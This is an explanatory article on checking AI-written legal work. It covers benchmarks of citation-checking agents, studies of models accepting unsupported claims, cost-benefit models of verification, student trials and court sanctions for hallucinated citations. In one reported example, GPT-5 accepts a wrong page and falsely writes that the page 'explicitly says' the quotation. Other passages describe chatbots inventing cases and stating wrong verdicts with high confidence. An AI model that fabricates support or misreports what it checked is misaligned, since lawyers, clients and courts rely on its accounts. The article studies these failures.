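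One excerpt cited *Mohawk*, 130 S. Ct. at 608–09, for two phrases in arguing that an early appeal would not "swallow the final judgment rule" or impose "institutional costs". GPT-5 looked up page 608 and found nothing. It then tried page 599, where the opinion begins, and found *Mohawk Industries v. Carpenter*, a 2009 Supreme Court decision. It searched the opinion and marked both quotations as correct.

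The agent still had to check the page numbers, which CourtListener's copy of the opinion doesn't include. At step 28 it searched the web for copies or quotations with page references. One result placed the first phrase at page 605 and the second at page 608. The agent left the pincite as pending and didn't flag it, because the missing page numbers didn't prove an error. A careful person would probably have followed up on page 605, which is outside the cited range, but the agent was almost out of steps.

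### What the checkers found and missed

The table compares the GPT-5 agent with Claude Code, Anthropic's agent software, running Claude Opus 4.8. The first six rows show recall and the last shows precision.

| | GPT-5 agent | Claude Code with Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Nonexistent case | 100% | 94% |
| Wrong case name | 100% | 84% |
| Wrong page | 53% | 4% |
| Altered quotation | 95% | 72% |
| Misstated holding | 83% | 66% |
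| All errors | 84% | 63% |
| Flags that were right | 41% | 76% |

Without search tools, GPT-5 found only 58% of the errors, so the tools helped a lot. Many of the agent's remaining misses had little to do with legal judgment. It ran out of steps before reaching 37% of the errors it missed, and missed another 31% through slips such as stopping early or returning its answer in the wrong format. In 40% of excerpts it looked up the same citation more than once. Newer models and a higher step limit would probably fix much of this, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both replaced the models tested.

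The perfect score on nonexistent cases is less impressive than it looks, because a chatbot's inventions are usually more plausible than the planted references. To make sure those were false, the researchers used series of law reports that don't exist, such as a fourth series of the California Reporter. An invented Westlaw number, by contrast, looks just like the number of a real unpublished decision, and a checker without access to Westlaw may find nothing for either.

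The share of flags that were right would also be much lower in practice, because about a quarter of the citations in the benchmark contain an error, far more than in most briefs. If the test entries had the same mix as the whole benchmark, the GPT-5 agent raised about 40 false flags for every 100 sound citations, and Claude Code about six. At those rates, if 2% of 1,000 citations from ordinary briefs were wrong, Claude Code would find about 13 of the 20 errors and raise about 63 false alarms, so only about one flag in six would be right. GPT-5 would find 17 errors and raise almost 400 false alarms. These figures are rough because one citation can receive several flags, but with so many false alarms, a lawyer might soon stop taking the flags seriously.

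### Closed databases

Many of the false alarms come from gaps in the free databases. American court opinions are in the public domain, but no free service has all of them. CourtListener had no match for about 10% of the citations that Liu and colleagues collected, mostly because lawyers had cited the cases by Westlaw or Lexis number. The test included 132 correct citations of this kind. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from 2025, flagged 66% of them as hallucinated, GPT-5 flagged 25%, and Claude Code flagged 11%.

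The better agents looked for evidence elsewhere. GPT-5 couldn't find *Walters v. Benedict College*, an unpublished 2006 decision, on CourtListener. It searched the web, found a document from another federal case that cited the decision under the same Westlaw number, and accepted the citation as genuine.

Missing page numbers are harder to work around, since the official pagination often comes from commercial publishers. About a fifth of the opinions the agents retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers, which helps explain the poor results on pincites. Checkers also can't use CourtListener to find out whether a case is still good law.

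Law firms can pay for a better database, though providers charge up to $100 per query, but self-represented litigants usually can't. Canada has a free public database, CanLII, that covers courts throughout the country, and an Ontario tribunal has remarked that a simple search there is enough to check whether a case exists. A checker built into Westlaw or Lexis would have fewer of these problems, but Liu and colleagues did not test one.

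### Claims the opinion does not contain

Access to the full opinion doesn't prevent every error. In *When Citations Mislead?*, Demir and Canbaz (2026) gave seven models the complete text of a decision and asked whether it supported a particular claim. Their benchmark, PARCEL, uses the short explanations that American lawyers put in parentheses after a citation, such as a note that the court held a certain crime eligible for bail.

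A language model wrote 849 accurate explanations of 85 recent decisions by New York's highest court, and then wrote false versions. Half of the resulting 3,396 claims contradict the opinion, for example by reversing the outcome or attributing the majority's view to a dissent. Another quarter add something plausible that isn't in the opinion, such as reliance on a precedent the court never cited.

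The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, classified 97% of the claims correctly, though it also seems to have written them, which may have helped. On average, the seven models accepted 15.4% of the absent claims as supported, but only 4.3% of the contradicted ones. Llama 3.3 70B, a weak model, accepted almost half of the absent claims. Without it, the average for absent claims falls to about 10%.

Absent claims are harder to catch than contradicted ones because the model has to establish that nothing in the whole opinion supports them, whereas one conflicting sentence is enough to reject a contradicted claim. A missing board approval was hard to spot in the start-ups' ownership records for the same reason.

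Models also fill gaps with outside knowledge. One claim described an appeal as involving "leaving the scene of a personal injury accident". Most models accepted it, although the opinion mentions only a violation of section 600(2)(a) of the state's traffic law, which covers that offence. PARCEL counts accepting the claim as an error, but many lawyers would accept it too, so the 15% includes some debatable cases. Filling gaps this way is still dangerous in a checker, because the model could approve a valid legal rule attributed to a case that never states it.

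The models often failed on different claims. All seven failed on only eight of the 3,396 claims, and three or more failed on 290. Running two or three different models on the same brief should therefore catch more errors than running one model several times.

### The right case at the wrong page

*Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026) tested a narrower version of the same skill in 14 configurations of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models, using about 2,000 citations from court opinions and 750 from briefs. Each model received a passage and the text of the page cited in it, and had to decide whether the page supported the passage.

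When Verma replaced the cited case with an unrelated one, the models caught 93% to 100% of the errors. When the replacement was another case cited nearby in the same opinion, they caught 74% to 93%. When only the page number was wrong, they caught 37% to 61% of the errors in opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs. GPT-5.4, even with extended reasoning, missed 40% of the wrong page numbers in opinions and 18% in briefs.

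In one example, a passage quoted a court as saying that "statements must be analyzed in context". Verma changed the cited page from 364 to 371, where the court discusses competition among Atlantic City casinos. GPT-5 accepted the citation and wrote that the page "explicitly says" something close to the quotation, which it doesn't. GPT-5 invented an explanation like this for about two-thirds of the wrong pages it accepted. A lawyer who reads only the explanation would be more confident in the citation than before the check.

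Most of the wrong-page examples contained a direct quotation. In 92% of those that GPT-5 missed, the quoted words were nowhere on the page, so an ordinary text search would have exposed the error. A good checker should therefore start with a text search and use the language model only for propositions that the brief states without quoting.

Verma also told the models to look for the quoted words and not to accept a page just because it was on the same topic. The models then caught more errors but also rejected more valid citations. On court opinions, Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 78% of the wrong pages, up from 59%, but wrongly rejected 36% of the valid citations, up from 12%. Verma concludes that stricter instructions make models more likely to reject any citation, valid or not. That fits most of the models, but on briefs Claude Opus 4.6 caught 77% of the wrong pages, up from 54%, and wrongly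 rejected only 7% of the valid citations, up from 5%.

A wrong page number rarely changes anyone's advice. Testing whether a checker catches one still matters, because finding misstated holdings also requires telling a passage that supports a sentence from one that merely discusses the same subject. New South Wales forbids lawyers to verify citations solely with generative AI, which seems a sensible limit.

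### How well people check

Courts and bar associations make a person responsible for checking AI-written work. Nobody seems to have tested how well practising lawyers do this by giving them AI-written work with known errors and counting how many they find. Williams considers this detection rate the most critical measure of appropriate reliance. He mentions a review of more than fifty studies of reliance on generative AI in general, but knows of no research on whether self-represented litigants can judge the quality of AI-written legal text.

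The closest measure of human accuracy comes from Verma's quality control, in which three legal analysts with litigation experience judged 23 citations from each collection without seeing the expected answers. They agreed with those answers 88% of the time for opinions and 84% for briefs. Some of the disagreements are probably faults in the test, because a wrong page can happen to support the same point. Still, trained analysts with only a short list of citations to judge differed from the expected answer about one time in seven.

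Lawyers also missed errors before AI. When Liu and colleagues reviewed their agent's supposed false alarms, they found 17 real errors in the original appeal briefs, including "Plyer v. Doe" for *Plyler v. Doe* and a citation to volume 587 of the Supreme Court's reports instead of volume 567. These errors would not have misled a judge for long, but everyone who proofread the briefs missed them.

More serious failures end up in court records. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a public tracker that lists 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026. It also mentions filings that a federal court reviewed in October 2026. Their author admitted taking propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them. Other lawyers have told courts that they lacked time to check carefully, and the firm's written policy in *Withers* didn't prevent the error. In many of these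 cases nobody checked properly, so they are poor evidence of how well proper checking works. The tracker can't provide an error rate either, because nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings were sound or contain unnoticed errors.

Opposing lawyers don't always catch the errors either. In *Noland v. Land of the Free*, a 2025 California appeal that Verma discusses, the other side's lawyers didn't alert the court to fabricated citations and apparently learned of them only when the court raised the matter.

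Lawyers who do check describe the same difficulty that the software has. A public defender interviewed by Cheong and colleagues said that the AI tools from Westlaw and Lexis often cite cases that don't support the claims in their answers. For instance, a tool asked whether Missouri recognises temporary insanity might describe a split among the state's courts and cite a case for one side. The lawyer has to read the case to find out that it doesn't support the claim.

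### Signs of over-reliance

A confident tone encourages people to accept wrong output. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (John, Singh and Panachakel, 2026) tested three chatbots on 60 scenarios in Indian contract law and had them rate their confidence out of 10. Meta AI gave a wrong verdict and rated its confidence at 9 or higher in 31.7% of the scenarios, Perplexity in 15.0% and ChatGPT in 6.7%. The prompt told the chatbots to answer as a senior judge and give a definite verdict, which probably raised the ratings.

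John and colleagues also surveyed 380 Indian law students. Those who had come across fabricated citations more than once rated their own checking at 4.2 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.8 for those who never had. The researchers suggest that students start checking after a bad experience, but students who check more could also simply find more fabrications. The survey measured how often students say they check, not how many errors they catch.

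Minnesota Law's *AI and the Future of Human Legal Reasoning* describes a randomised trial in which about 100 law students wrote a memo summarising a legal rule from a set of sources, half of them using AI. The AI group did much better, and also did better on the next memo, when nobody was allowed to use AI. According to Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?*, written by a consultant who had commented on a draft of the study, everyone then had 20 minutes to revise that second memo with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Weaker memos often improved, but stronger ones sometimes got worse.

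The researchers think AI replaced careful thought in those cases. That is plausible, but some of the decline might have happened anyway, because students who score unusually well on one draft tend to score closer to average on the next. No group revised its memos without AI for comparison.

Insurance Thought Leadership's *How AI Can Significantly Improve Legal Work* describes another trial, which compared law students using a retrieval tool, a reasoning model or no AI. Trials like these can show whether AI improves the finished work. To measure how well students catch errors, researchers would also need to know which errors were in the output each student saw and count how many remained at the end.

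### Why reading the output cannot reveal an omission

In *Law or Flaw*, Shostak, Wintz and Petkovsek (2026) gave undergraduates either an excerpt from a court decision or an AI summary of it, then asked both groups the same questions. Students with the summary could not answer correctly or fully, because it lacked the depth of the original. A summary written by a person might have had the same effect.

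As Williams argues, nothing in a text shows what it leaves out, so reading it more carefully won't reveal the omission. Suppose a brief on a landlord's duty to make repairs cites five cases accurately. The brief is complete if no other decision matters, but badly incomplete if the state's appeals court changed the rule last month. Comparing the brief with the five cases gives the same result either way, so a reviewer needs information from another source to tell the difference.

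A summary of a single document can be checked against that document. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (Farzi, Dietz and Lewis, 2026) describes a prototype for checking summaries of depositions, the transcripts of sworn testimony that lawyers take before a trial, which can run to hundreds of pages. The software extracts a list of key facts from the transcript, each with its page and line numbers, and marks whether the summary covers each fact fully, partly or not at all. It also checks the summary's own citations. In one example, a summary refers to a $10 million life insurance policy, but the cited lines mention the amount and not life insurance.

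The list makes an omission visible as an item that a lawyer can click on. However, a language model writes the list, so any fact the model overlooks will be missing from both the list and the warnings. Farzi and colleagues present the software as a demonstration and report no test of whether lawyers catch more errors with it. They cite a 2021 study by Milda Norkute and colleagues in which highlighting the source text increased legal experts' trust and reduced their editing time. More trust and less editing don't show that the experts found more mistakes, and could even mean that they found fewer.

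A lawyer can also check a summary by sampling the transcript. Suppose she reads some randomly chosen pages, notes 15 important facts and looks for each one in the summary. If the summary leaves out 20% of the important facts, she has about a 96% chance of noticing at least one gap (1 − 0.8^15). If it leaves out 2%, her chance is only about 26%. Sampling is therefore good at detecting a summary with many omissions, but it could easily miss the one omitted admission that could decide the case.

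Legal research has no transcript to sample from, so the lawyer needs to use a citator and run her own search. The search works best if she does it before reading the draft, because otherwise she will probably look for the cases and issues the draft raised.

A second reviewer can help estimate how many relevant authorities are still missing, by a method ecologists use to count animals. Suppose two lawyers research the same issue separately. One finds 10 relevant authorities, the other finds 8, and 6 are on both lists. The estimated total is 10 × 8 ÷ 6, or about 13. They have found 12 between them, so probably about one is missing. The estimate depends on the searches being independent. If both lawyers use the same AI tool and get the same 8 cases, the formula gives a total of 8, however many cases the tool missed.

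### A brief with 40 citations

Suppose a brief has 40 citations, and each independently has a 2% chance of being wrong. The chance that all 40 are right is 0.98^40, or about 45%, so the chance of at least one error is about 55%.

If a checker finds 84% of the errors, as the GPT-5 agent did, and the lawyer corrects every error it finds, each citation has a 0.32% chance of containing an uncorrected error (2% × 16%). The chance of at least one uncorrected error in the brief is then 1 − 0.9968^40, or about 12%. With Claude Code's 63% detection rate, it is about 26%. A firm that files 100 such briefs a year would file about 12 with a bad citation after the GPT-5 agent's check, compared with 55 without any check.

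The calculation assumes that one wrong citation doesn't make another more likely, and that the checker is equally likely to catch each error. Neither assumption is quite true. For example, a tool that misunderstands a legal test may misstate every case it cites for that test. If errors always came in pairs, the chance of at least one error in the brief before checking would fall from 55% to about 33%, but each brief with errors would have at least two.

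The checker also misses some kinds of error more often than others. If all of the errors were wrong page numbers, of which the GPT-5 agent found 53%, the chance of a surviving error would be about 31%. If they were all nonexistent cases of the kind in the benchmark, it would be close to zero. So the 12% depends heavily on the mix of errors, and the surviving errors will mostly be hard to see.

This also limits the value of a second check. If two checks are independent and each finds 84% of the errors, the second reduces the chance of a surviving error from 12% to about 2%. But suppose half of the errors are easy and every check finds them, while each check finds 68% of the hard ones. One check still finds 84% overall, and a second reduces the chance of a surviving error only to about 4%. If the same model does both checks and tends to miss the same errors, the second may hardly help.

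The lawyer also has to act on the flags. If she is tired of false alarms and dismisses a quarter of the correct flags, the 84% falls to 63%, and the chance of filing a bad citation goes back up to about 26%. The calculation covers only the 40 citations in the brief, so it doesn't account for a controlling case that the brief never mentions.

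## Whether checking uses up the time saved

A lawyer who opens every case cited in an AI draft and searches for whatever the draft left out has done what courts ask of her, but she may have spent as long as she would have spent writing the draft herself. Joshua Yuvaraj, who lectures in law at the University of Auckland, predicts in *The Verification-Value Paradox* (2025) that lawyers will have to spend most of the time they gain from AI on checking its output, which makes its net value to them "often negligible".

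### The paradox, premise by premise

Yuvaraj set out the argument for general readers in *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (2025). It has three premises:

1. Lawyers owe courts and clients accuracy, and must stand by everything they produce.
2. Language models can't tell whether what they write is true, and lawyers can't see how a model reached its answer, so lawyers must check the output in full.
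3. Full checking costs about as much as the tool saved.

He calls the conclusion a hypothesis. *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), a practising lawyer's critique on the Canadian legal site Slaw, faults him for having no data on how long anything takes.

Few lawyers would dispute the duty of accuracy, but the rules require less than exhaustive checking. Rule 11 requires a reasonable inquiry, and the American Bar Association says the amount of checking needed depends on the tool and the task. Guidance on legal research is closer to Yuvaraj's standard. Williams notes that New York City's bar association advises lawyers to supplement AI research with their own, and a lawyer who follows that advice strictly does the research twice.

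How much time checking adds also depends on what the lawyer would have done without the tool. She would have to read any case she found herself before citing it, so reading the cases in an AI draft is mostly not extra work. The extra work is looking into cases that turn out to be useless or invented, and searching for the ones the draft missed. The critic at Slaw similarly argues that lawyers already check junior colleagues' memos and that editing a decent draft is faster than writing one.

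The same critic claims that many litigators don't read the cases they rely on and copy citations from old briefs. If that is true, it supports Yuvaraj's argument, because checking AI output would add reading time that those lawyers' old method didn't include.

### Cheap checks and expensive ones

Some outputs take almost as long to check as to produce. Public defenders told Cheong and colleagues that they would let AI make a first pass through recorded evidence but would still watch the recordings themselves, partly to catch what the tool had missed. The tool might show them where to look first, but it wouldn't save them any viewing. But a lawyer can check the notice period in a contract in half a minute if the tool highlights the clause.

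How long a check takes depends on the form of the AI tool's output, while the stakes determine how much checking is worth doing. Law Journal Newsletters (2026) mixes these up when it claims that checking takes little effort for low-stakes tasks and a lot for core legal work. If a tool quotes the date of a debtor's last payment, for example, that date is quick to check even if the debtor's wages depend on it.

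Yuvaraj also thinks the need to check grows as lawyers come to trust a tool, because mistakes then do clients more harm. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) gives a reason to doubt that checking time must grow too. He treats checking as a search in which each further minute is less likely to turn up an error. Suppose an error takes five minutes on average to find, ten minutes to fix, and ten hours to deal with if missed. His formula then gives a best checking time of about 12 minutes per draft if one draft in ten contains an error, and under a minute if one in a hundred does.

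In both cases, about 0.85% of the drafts go out with an error. A worker who checks just enough works faster with a better tool, but the finished work doesn't get more accurate until the tool is so good that checking is no longer worthwhile.

Legal work fits this model badly in one respect, because spending longer on a brief doesn't reveal a case it omits. The worker also has to know the tool's error rate. Lijo calculates that she would have to check 352 drafts in a row without finding an error to be 95% confident that the rate was low enough to stop checking. Few lawyers produce that many documents of one kind, and underestimating the rate can let errors through. When Lijo told an AI reviewer that a drafting model's error rate was a tenth of its true value, the reviewer skipped most of its checks and missed a wrong figure in 22.5% of the briefs. When given the true rate, it missed none.

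On GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional work, fully checking and repairing GPT-5's output would have used up most of the time saved, but not all of it. OpenAI announced that models could do the test's tasks roughly 100 times faster than experts. Lijo calculates that review time alone would limit the speedup from GPT-5 to 3.6 times, even if every output were correct. An expert who reviewed every output and redid the failures would have finished 1.12 to 1.39 times as fast as one working alone, a saving of 11% to 28%.

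### What the trials measured

Most randomised trials of AI in legal work have used students. The first, *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024), found that students with GPT-4 worked much faster, but their legal analysis was only slightly and unevenly better.

Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026) tested newer tools in *AI-Powered Lawyering*, whose results have circulated since early 2025. They gave 127 students at two American law schools six assignments, including a client email, a research memo and a non-disclosure agreement. Each student did two with o1-preview (an early OpenAI reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering), two with Vincent AI (vLex's retrieval tool) and two without AI. The researchers rotated the tools so that, across the group, students did every assignment in all three ways.

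Law professors marked the work from 1 to 7 on accuracy, analysis, organisation, clarity and professionalism, according to AEA RCT Registry's *The Impact of Specialized AI tools for Lawyering Tasks* (2024). The table compares the results with those of students who had no AI, using figures LawNext reported from the working paper.

| | o1-preview | Vincent AI |
|---|---|---|
| Time, in five of the six assignments | 12–28% less | 14–37% less |
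| Quality, in four of the six | 10–28% higher | 8–15% higher |
| Hallucinations left in the finished work | 11 | 3 |

Neither o1-preview nor Vincent AI improved students' work on the non-disclosure agreement, the only transactional task. The gains in quality came mostly from clarity, organisation and professionalism, and the evidence on accuracy was mixed. *New Research from Michigan Law Professors Supports Real-World Value of AI* (Needham, 2025) reports that students using Vincent AI left in about as many hallucinations as students working without AI. If every student finished both assignments, each condition covers 254 pieces of work, which works out to roughly four hallucinations per 100 with o1-preview and one per 100 with Vincent AI.

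The students reported their own total minutes, so the savings already account for any checking they did. But the trial didn't measure checking time separately, and the students didn't have to answer to a client or a judge. A lawyer preparing a real filing would probably check more and save less time.

The trial's productivity figures are also easy to misread. The published version reports gains of 50% to 130%, with productivity measured as the quality score divided by the minutes spent. Someone who did 28% better work in 28% less time would gain only 78% (1.28 ÷ 0.72), and the table shows no better result than that for o1-preview. The higher figures probably come from averaging each student's own ratio, which lets a few very quick students raise the mean. They are therefore a poor basis for expecting a law firm to double its output.

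Minnesota Law reports that in the 2026 Minnesota trial described earlier, students who used AI to summarise a legal rule finished sooner and produced memos that were 50% to 70% better. The researchers had supplied the five sources, so the students did not have to check whether a case existed or whether a better one was missing. According to Midwest Frontier AI, the researchers advise against using AI when time is artificially short or the lawyer is tired, which is when many lawyers will be most tempted to use it.

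### A trial with the checking built in

The best evidence against the paradox is *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026). A default judgment is a ruling for the plaintiff when the defendant doesn't respond. The researchers worked with court staff in Los Angeles to build a tool that reads the file in a debt case and reports whether the claim meets each of seven legal requirements, such as filing within four years of the last payment. The tool quotes the passages it relied on and discards any quotation it can't find in the file.

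The researchers trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and gave the tool to a randomly chosen half. Each student then reviewed 12 cases, spending at most ten minutes on each. The task was to review the tool's answers, so the measured time included all of the checking. Students with the tool spent 25.9% less time on each requirement, or about a minute and a half less per case, and were 6.0% more accurate.

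The gains were largest where a reviewer must search many pages for one fact. The tool cut the time spent on the last payment date and time limit by 34% and errors by 47%. For checking whether the amount requested matched the complaint, it cut time by 24% but errors by only 5%. The students caught most of the tool's mistakes, but they accepted some in cases that students without the tool had judged correctly.

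The students were beginners working from a checklist, and experienced court staff might gain less. But premise three is false in this case, because the students saved time and were more accurate even after full checking.

How a tool presents its output seems to matter a lot. Worledge and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Nielsen and colleagues in which 206 law students read legal complaints. AI highlighting cut their time by 30% with no measured loss of quality, while AI summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality. In a 2025 survey of legal professionals reported by LawNext, 35% said easier checking would do most to increase their use of AI, compared with 21% who chose better accuracy.

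Evidence on practising lawyers is thinner. Worledge and colleagues mention a 2025 study by Tan and colleagues in which four software lawyers saved substantial time by using a tool to check dataset licences, but the study did not quantify any change in accuracy. Results from students may not carry over to experts. Lijo cites a trial in which experienced programmers took 19% longer when they used early-2025 AI tools, and a specialist in tax appeals may likewise gain little from a first draft. In a 2026 survey that Williams cites, 83% of in-house legal leaders could not measure whether their AI spending was working.

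### The net gain, worked through

Austin's *The Verification-Value Paradox* (2026), a blog post about Yuvaraj's paper, gives the paradox as an equation: net value is efficiency gains minus verification costs. That leaves out the errors that survive the check. A fuller version, which borrows from Lijo, is:

**Net gain = drafting time saved − checking time − correction time − expected cost of extra errors that slip through**

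The last term is the added chance of a serious error, compared with doing the work by hand, multiplied by the hours needed to fix it. It counts only added errors because lawyers make mistakes without AI too. If the tool reduces serious errors, as it did in the default judgment trial, the term becomes a gain.

The table applies the formula to two tasks, with two ways of checking each. All inputs are illustrative. The contract summary takes 90 minutes by hand and five minutes with the tool. The appeal brief takes 40 hours by hand, and the lawyer gets a usable AI draft in four hours. Checking every source in the brief takes 24 hours: ten to read 40 cited cases at 15 minutes each, six to search for missing authority, and eight to compare the facts with the trial record.

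| | Summary, key points checked | Summary, whole contract reread | Brief, every source read | Brief, citations left to software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting time saved | 85 min | 85 min | 36 h | 36 h |
| Checking time | 20 min | 60 min | 24 h | 14 h |
| Correction time | 5 min | 5 min | 6 h | 6 h |
| Added chance of a serious error | 5% | 0% | 2% | 12% |
| Cost of a serious error | 5 h | 5 h | 200 h | 200 h |
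| Expected cost of errors | 15 min | 0 | 4 h | 24 h |
| Net gain | 45 min | 20 min | 2 h | −8 h |

Checking only the key points of the summary saves the lawyer time overall if a serious error would lose her less than 20 hours. But once an error would lose her more than about 13 hours, she does better to reread the whole contract, which still saves 20 minutes however high the stakes are. That saving would disappear if rereading took 80 minutes.

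For the brief, two hours saved out of 40 is close to what Yuvaraj predicts. A small change in any one assumption would erase the gain, such as 18 minutes to read each case instead of 15, a 3% added chance of a serious error instead of 2%, or 300 hours lost to that error instead of 200. A serious error can exceed the 200 hours assumed here. Fortune (2026) reported a $110,000 sanction against two lawyers in Oregon over 23 fabricated citations and eight invented quotations, which equals 275 hours of work at $400 an hour.

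The last column shows why lawyers might skip the reading anyway. The lawyer who leaves citations to software saves 16 hours right away, but she won't notice the expected 24 hours of trouble until one of her briefs goes wrong. If the added chance of a serious error were 7% instead of 12%, her method would work as well as reading everything, but she has no way to look up the real figure.

The formula also leaves out any improvement in the argument. A draft that raises a point the lawyer would have missed might be worth more to the client than the time saved. In the student trial, analysis was better with o1-preview on three of the six assignments. A lawyer might therefore reasonably use the tool on an appeal even if it saved no time.

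The paradox describes appellate work reasonably well. Yuvaraj's main mistake is extending it to all research, drafting and document review. Much of document review consists of questions whose answers are on a particular page, which a lawyer can check quickly.

### When the filer does not check

When a lawyer files a brief without spending the ten hours it would take to read its 40 cases, the total time saved may be less than ten hours, because her opponent and the judge's law clerk each have to check whether the cases say what she claims. If both read all 40, they would spend 20 hours. In practice, both would have read the main cases anyway, so the extra time is what they spend looking for cases that don't exist and support that isn't there.

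A lawyer who replied to the critique at Slaw pointed out that someone looking for an invented case is "never going to find it" and may take a long time to be sure it doesn't exist. Newer models also cite more cases per document, which adds to the work. Courts can order the filer to pay the opponent's costs, but only after someone has checked the citations and found the problem.

Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan argue in *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper* (2026) that AI won't lower legal prices by default, partly because legal work is adversarial. If one side uses AI to produce a long motion in an afternoon, the other side still has to answer it.

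Some of the checking also takes up judges' time, which is hard to measure. Williams mentions at least one judge who improvised experiments on an AI tool's reliability while deciding a dispute. Solid figures on the hours that clerks and opposing lawyers spend on bad AI filings are hard to find, and counts of sanctions don't measure those hours.

The debt cases in Los Angeles give a better idea of what happens when a court has to do the checking and doesn't have enough time. Its staff receive as many as 30,000 requests for default judgment a year and spend about four minutes on each, with more than a dozen points to check. Defendants respond in only 6% of debt collection cases, so there is usually no opponent to notice a mistake. Worledge and colleagues audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment and found that 4% had defects that should have prevented judgment entirely. Another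 10% had inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount.

Nobody blames AI for those errors. But Worledge and colleagues warn that debt buyers may use AI to file more cases. If filings doubled while the staff stayed the same, the four minutes available for each filing would fall to two. AI could also ease the problem, because a tool like theirs would help the court catch up.

### People without lawyers

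More people are now filing without a lawyer. In *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work*, Zhang, Esposito and Yang (2026) calculate that someone represented themselves in 16.8% of federal civil cases not brought by prisoners in fiscal 2025. For nearly two decades the share had stayed between 9.5% and 12.1%. To separate the effect of AI from other trends, they compared these cases with prisoner petitions in the same 89 districts, presumably because prisoners have little access to chatbots. Self-representation rose by 6.6 percentage points relative to the petitions, or 5.7 points after they adjusted for earlier trends. All three work for micro1, which publishes legal AI benchmarks, but the court figures don't depend on the benchmarks.

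Zhang and colleagues' explanation is that AI makes drafting cheaper. Suppose a person has a 20% chance of winning a $5,000 claim without a lawyer, so that filing is worth $1,000 on average. If drafting the papers costs her the equivalent of $1,500 in time and effort, she drops the claim. If AI halves that to $750, she files. Their model holds her chance of winning fixed, so it leaves out the effect of errors. If invented cases in her papers cut that chance to 10%, filing is worth only $500 on average, less than the $750 it costs her, but she has no way of knowing this.

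Someone without legal training is likely to get worse answers than a lawyer would from the same tool. Lou and Shin (2026), in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*, point out that legal benchmarks use questions that experts have already cleaned up, with the relevant facts in order. People without legal training bury or omit important facts and bring in mistaken ideas about the law. Lou and Shin cite a 2025 study in which models given incomplete prompts silently assumed the missing facts 41.1% of the time. A tenant who doesn't mention that her landlord accepted a late payment may get confident advice based on the assumption that he didn't.

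Little is known about how people who use AI for legal problems check its advice. *Credible, Not Always Correct* (2026), a study of 153 Reddit accounts of such use, found that a minority compared the answers of several models and that some asked other users before acting. Both are poor substitutes for reading the case. Far more accounts didn't mention checking, though some of those people may have checked without saying so.

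A self-represented litigant's AI draft looks dangerous compared with a lawyer's work, but without AI most of these litigants would write the papers themselves, with many mistakes, or give up. Williams reports that AI can make an otherwise incoherent filing readable, and that some judges see better organised papers with arguments that are no better. The litigant may well benefit overall even if she checks nothing, but the court and the other side have to deal with the errors.

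A person who represents herself in court takes on much the same duties as a lawyer when she signs a filing. She can look up each citation in a free database, which will expose many of the invented cases. But to learn whether a real case governs her dispute, and whether a later decision has changed the rule, she would have to do the legal research she used the chatbot to avoid.

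## How courts hold lawyers responsible

A lawyer who files AI-written work without checking it answers first to the judge. American judges began dealing with this in *Mata v. Avianca*, an injury claim against an airline in which the plaintiff's lawyers cited decisions that ChatGPT had invented. One lawyer did the research and another signed the filing without reading the cases. When the airline's lawyers and then the judge could not find the decisions, the two lawyers stood by them. In June 2023 the judge fined them and their firm $5,000. He found bad faith because of "conscious avoidance" and misleading statements to the court, according to a review of the best-known orders by the legal data company Vaquill (2026).

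Judges have since become less willing to excuse the original mistake. In February 2026, the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, held in *Fletcher v. Experian* that lawyers can no longer claim they didn't know the risks of filing unverified AI output. Many trial judges now treat citing an invented case without checking it as equivalent to bad faith, even if the lawyer admits the mistake at once.

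### Counting the cases

In April 2025, Damien Charlotin, who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, started a database of court decisions about AI hallucinations. By June 2026 it had about 1,600 cases from 35 countries, according to AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). The United States had by far the most, followed by Canada, Australia and Britain. By November 23, 2026, the database had 2,334 cases, according to Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026).

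Most of the cases involve people without lawyers. Vaquill downloaded the data on October 12 and counted 1,492 American entries, of which 885 (59%) involved self-represented litigants and 587 (39%) involved lawyers. A separate British collection reached 100 entries that month. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) attributes 64% of them to people representing themselves and 18% to lawyers or their firms, with the rest mixed or unclear.

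Courts often don't find out which tool produced the error. They named a tool in only 117 of the 587 American lawyer entries. About 57 of those mention ChatGPT or another GPT model, and 30 to 40 mention a product sold to lawyers, such as CoCounsel or Lexis.

These figures don't give an error rate because the number of AI-assisted filings is unknown. A case enters the database only if someone notices the error, a judge discusses it, and Charlotin finds the decision. A warning and a suspension each count as one entry.

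Suppose lawyers file 100,000 AI-assisted briefs in a year, 2% of them cite an invented case, and judges discuss one in ten of those in their decisions. The database gains 200 entries. The next year lawyers file twice as many AI-assisted briefs, only 1% cite an invented case, and judges discuss one in five of those. The database gains 400 entries, although each brief is half as likely to cite an invented case.

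*AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, by Clio, which sells software to law firms, compares the number of known cases with the about 40 million American lawsuits filed since 2023 and finds one hallucination per 41,000 lawsuits. Most of those lawsuits probably never involved an AI-written brief, so the figure is a poor guide to how often such briefs contain hallucinations. Clio also acknowledges that some errors go unnoticed. Charlotin told Robert that he doesn't think there are "that many cases, all things considered".

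### Two rulings from 2025

In June 2025 Dame Victoria Sharp and another senior English judge decided two cases together under the name *Ayinde*. In the first, a trainee barrister acting for a homeless man against a London council had cited five decisions that did not exist. She denied using AI, but the judges did not accept her explanation. In the second, a claim for about £89 million against a Qatari bank, 18 of the 45 cited authorities did not exist. The client had done the research himself, partly with AI, and his solicitor had relied on it without checking.

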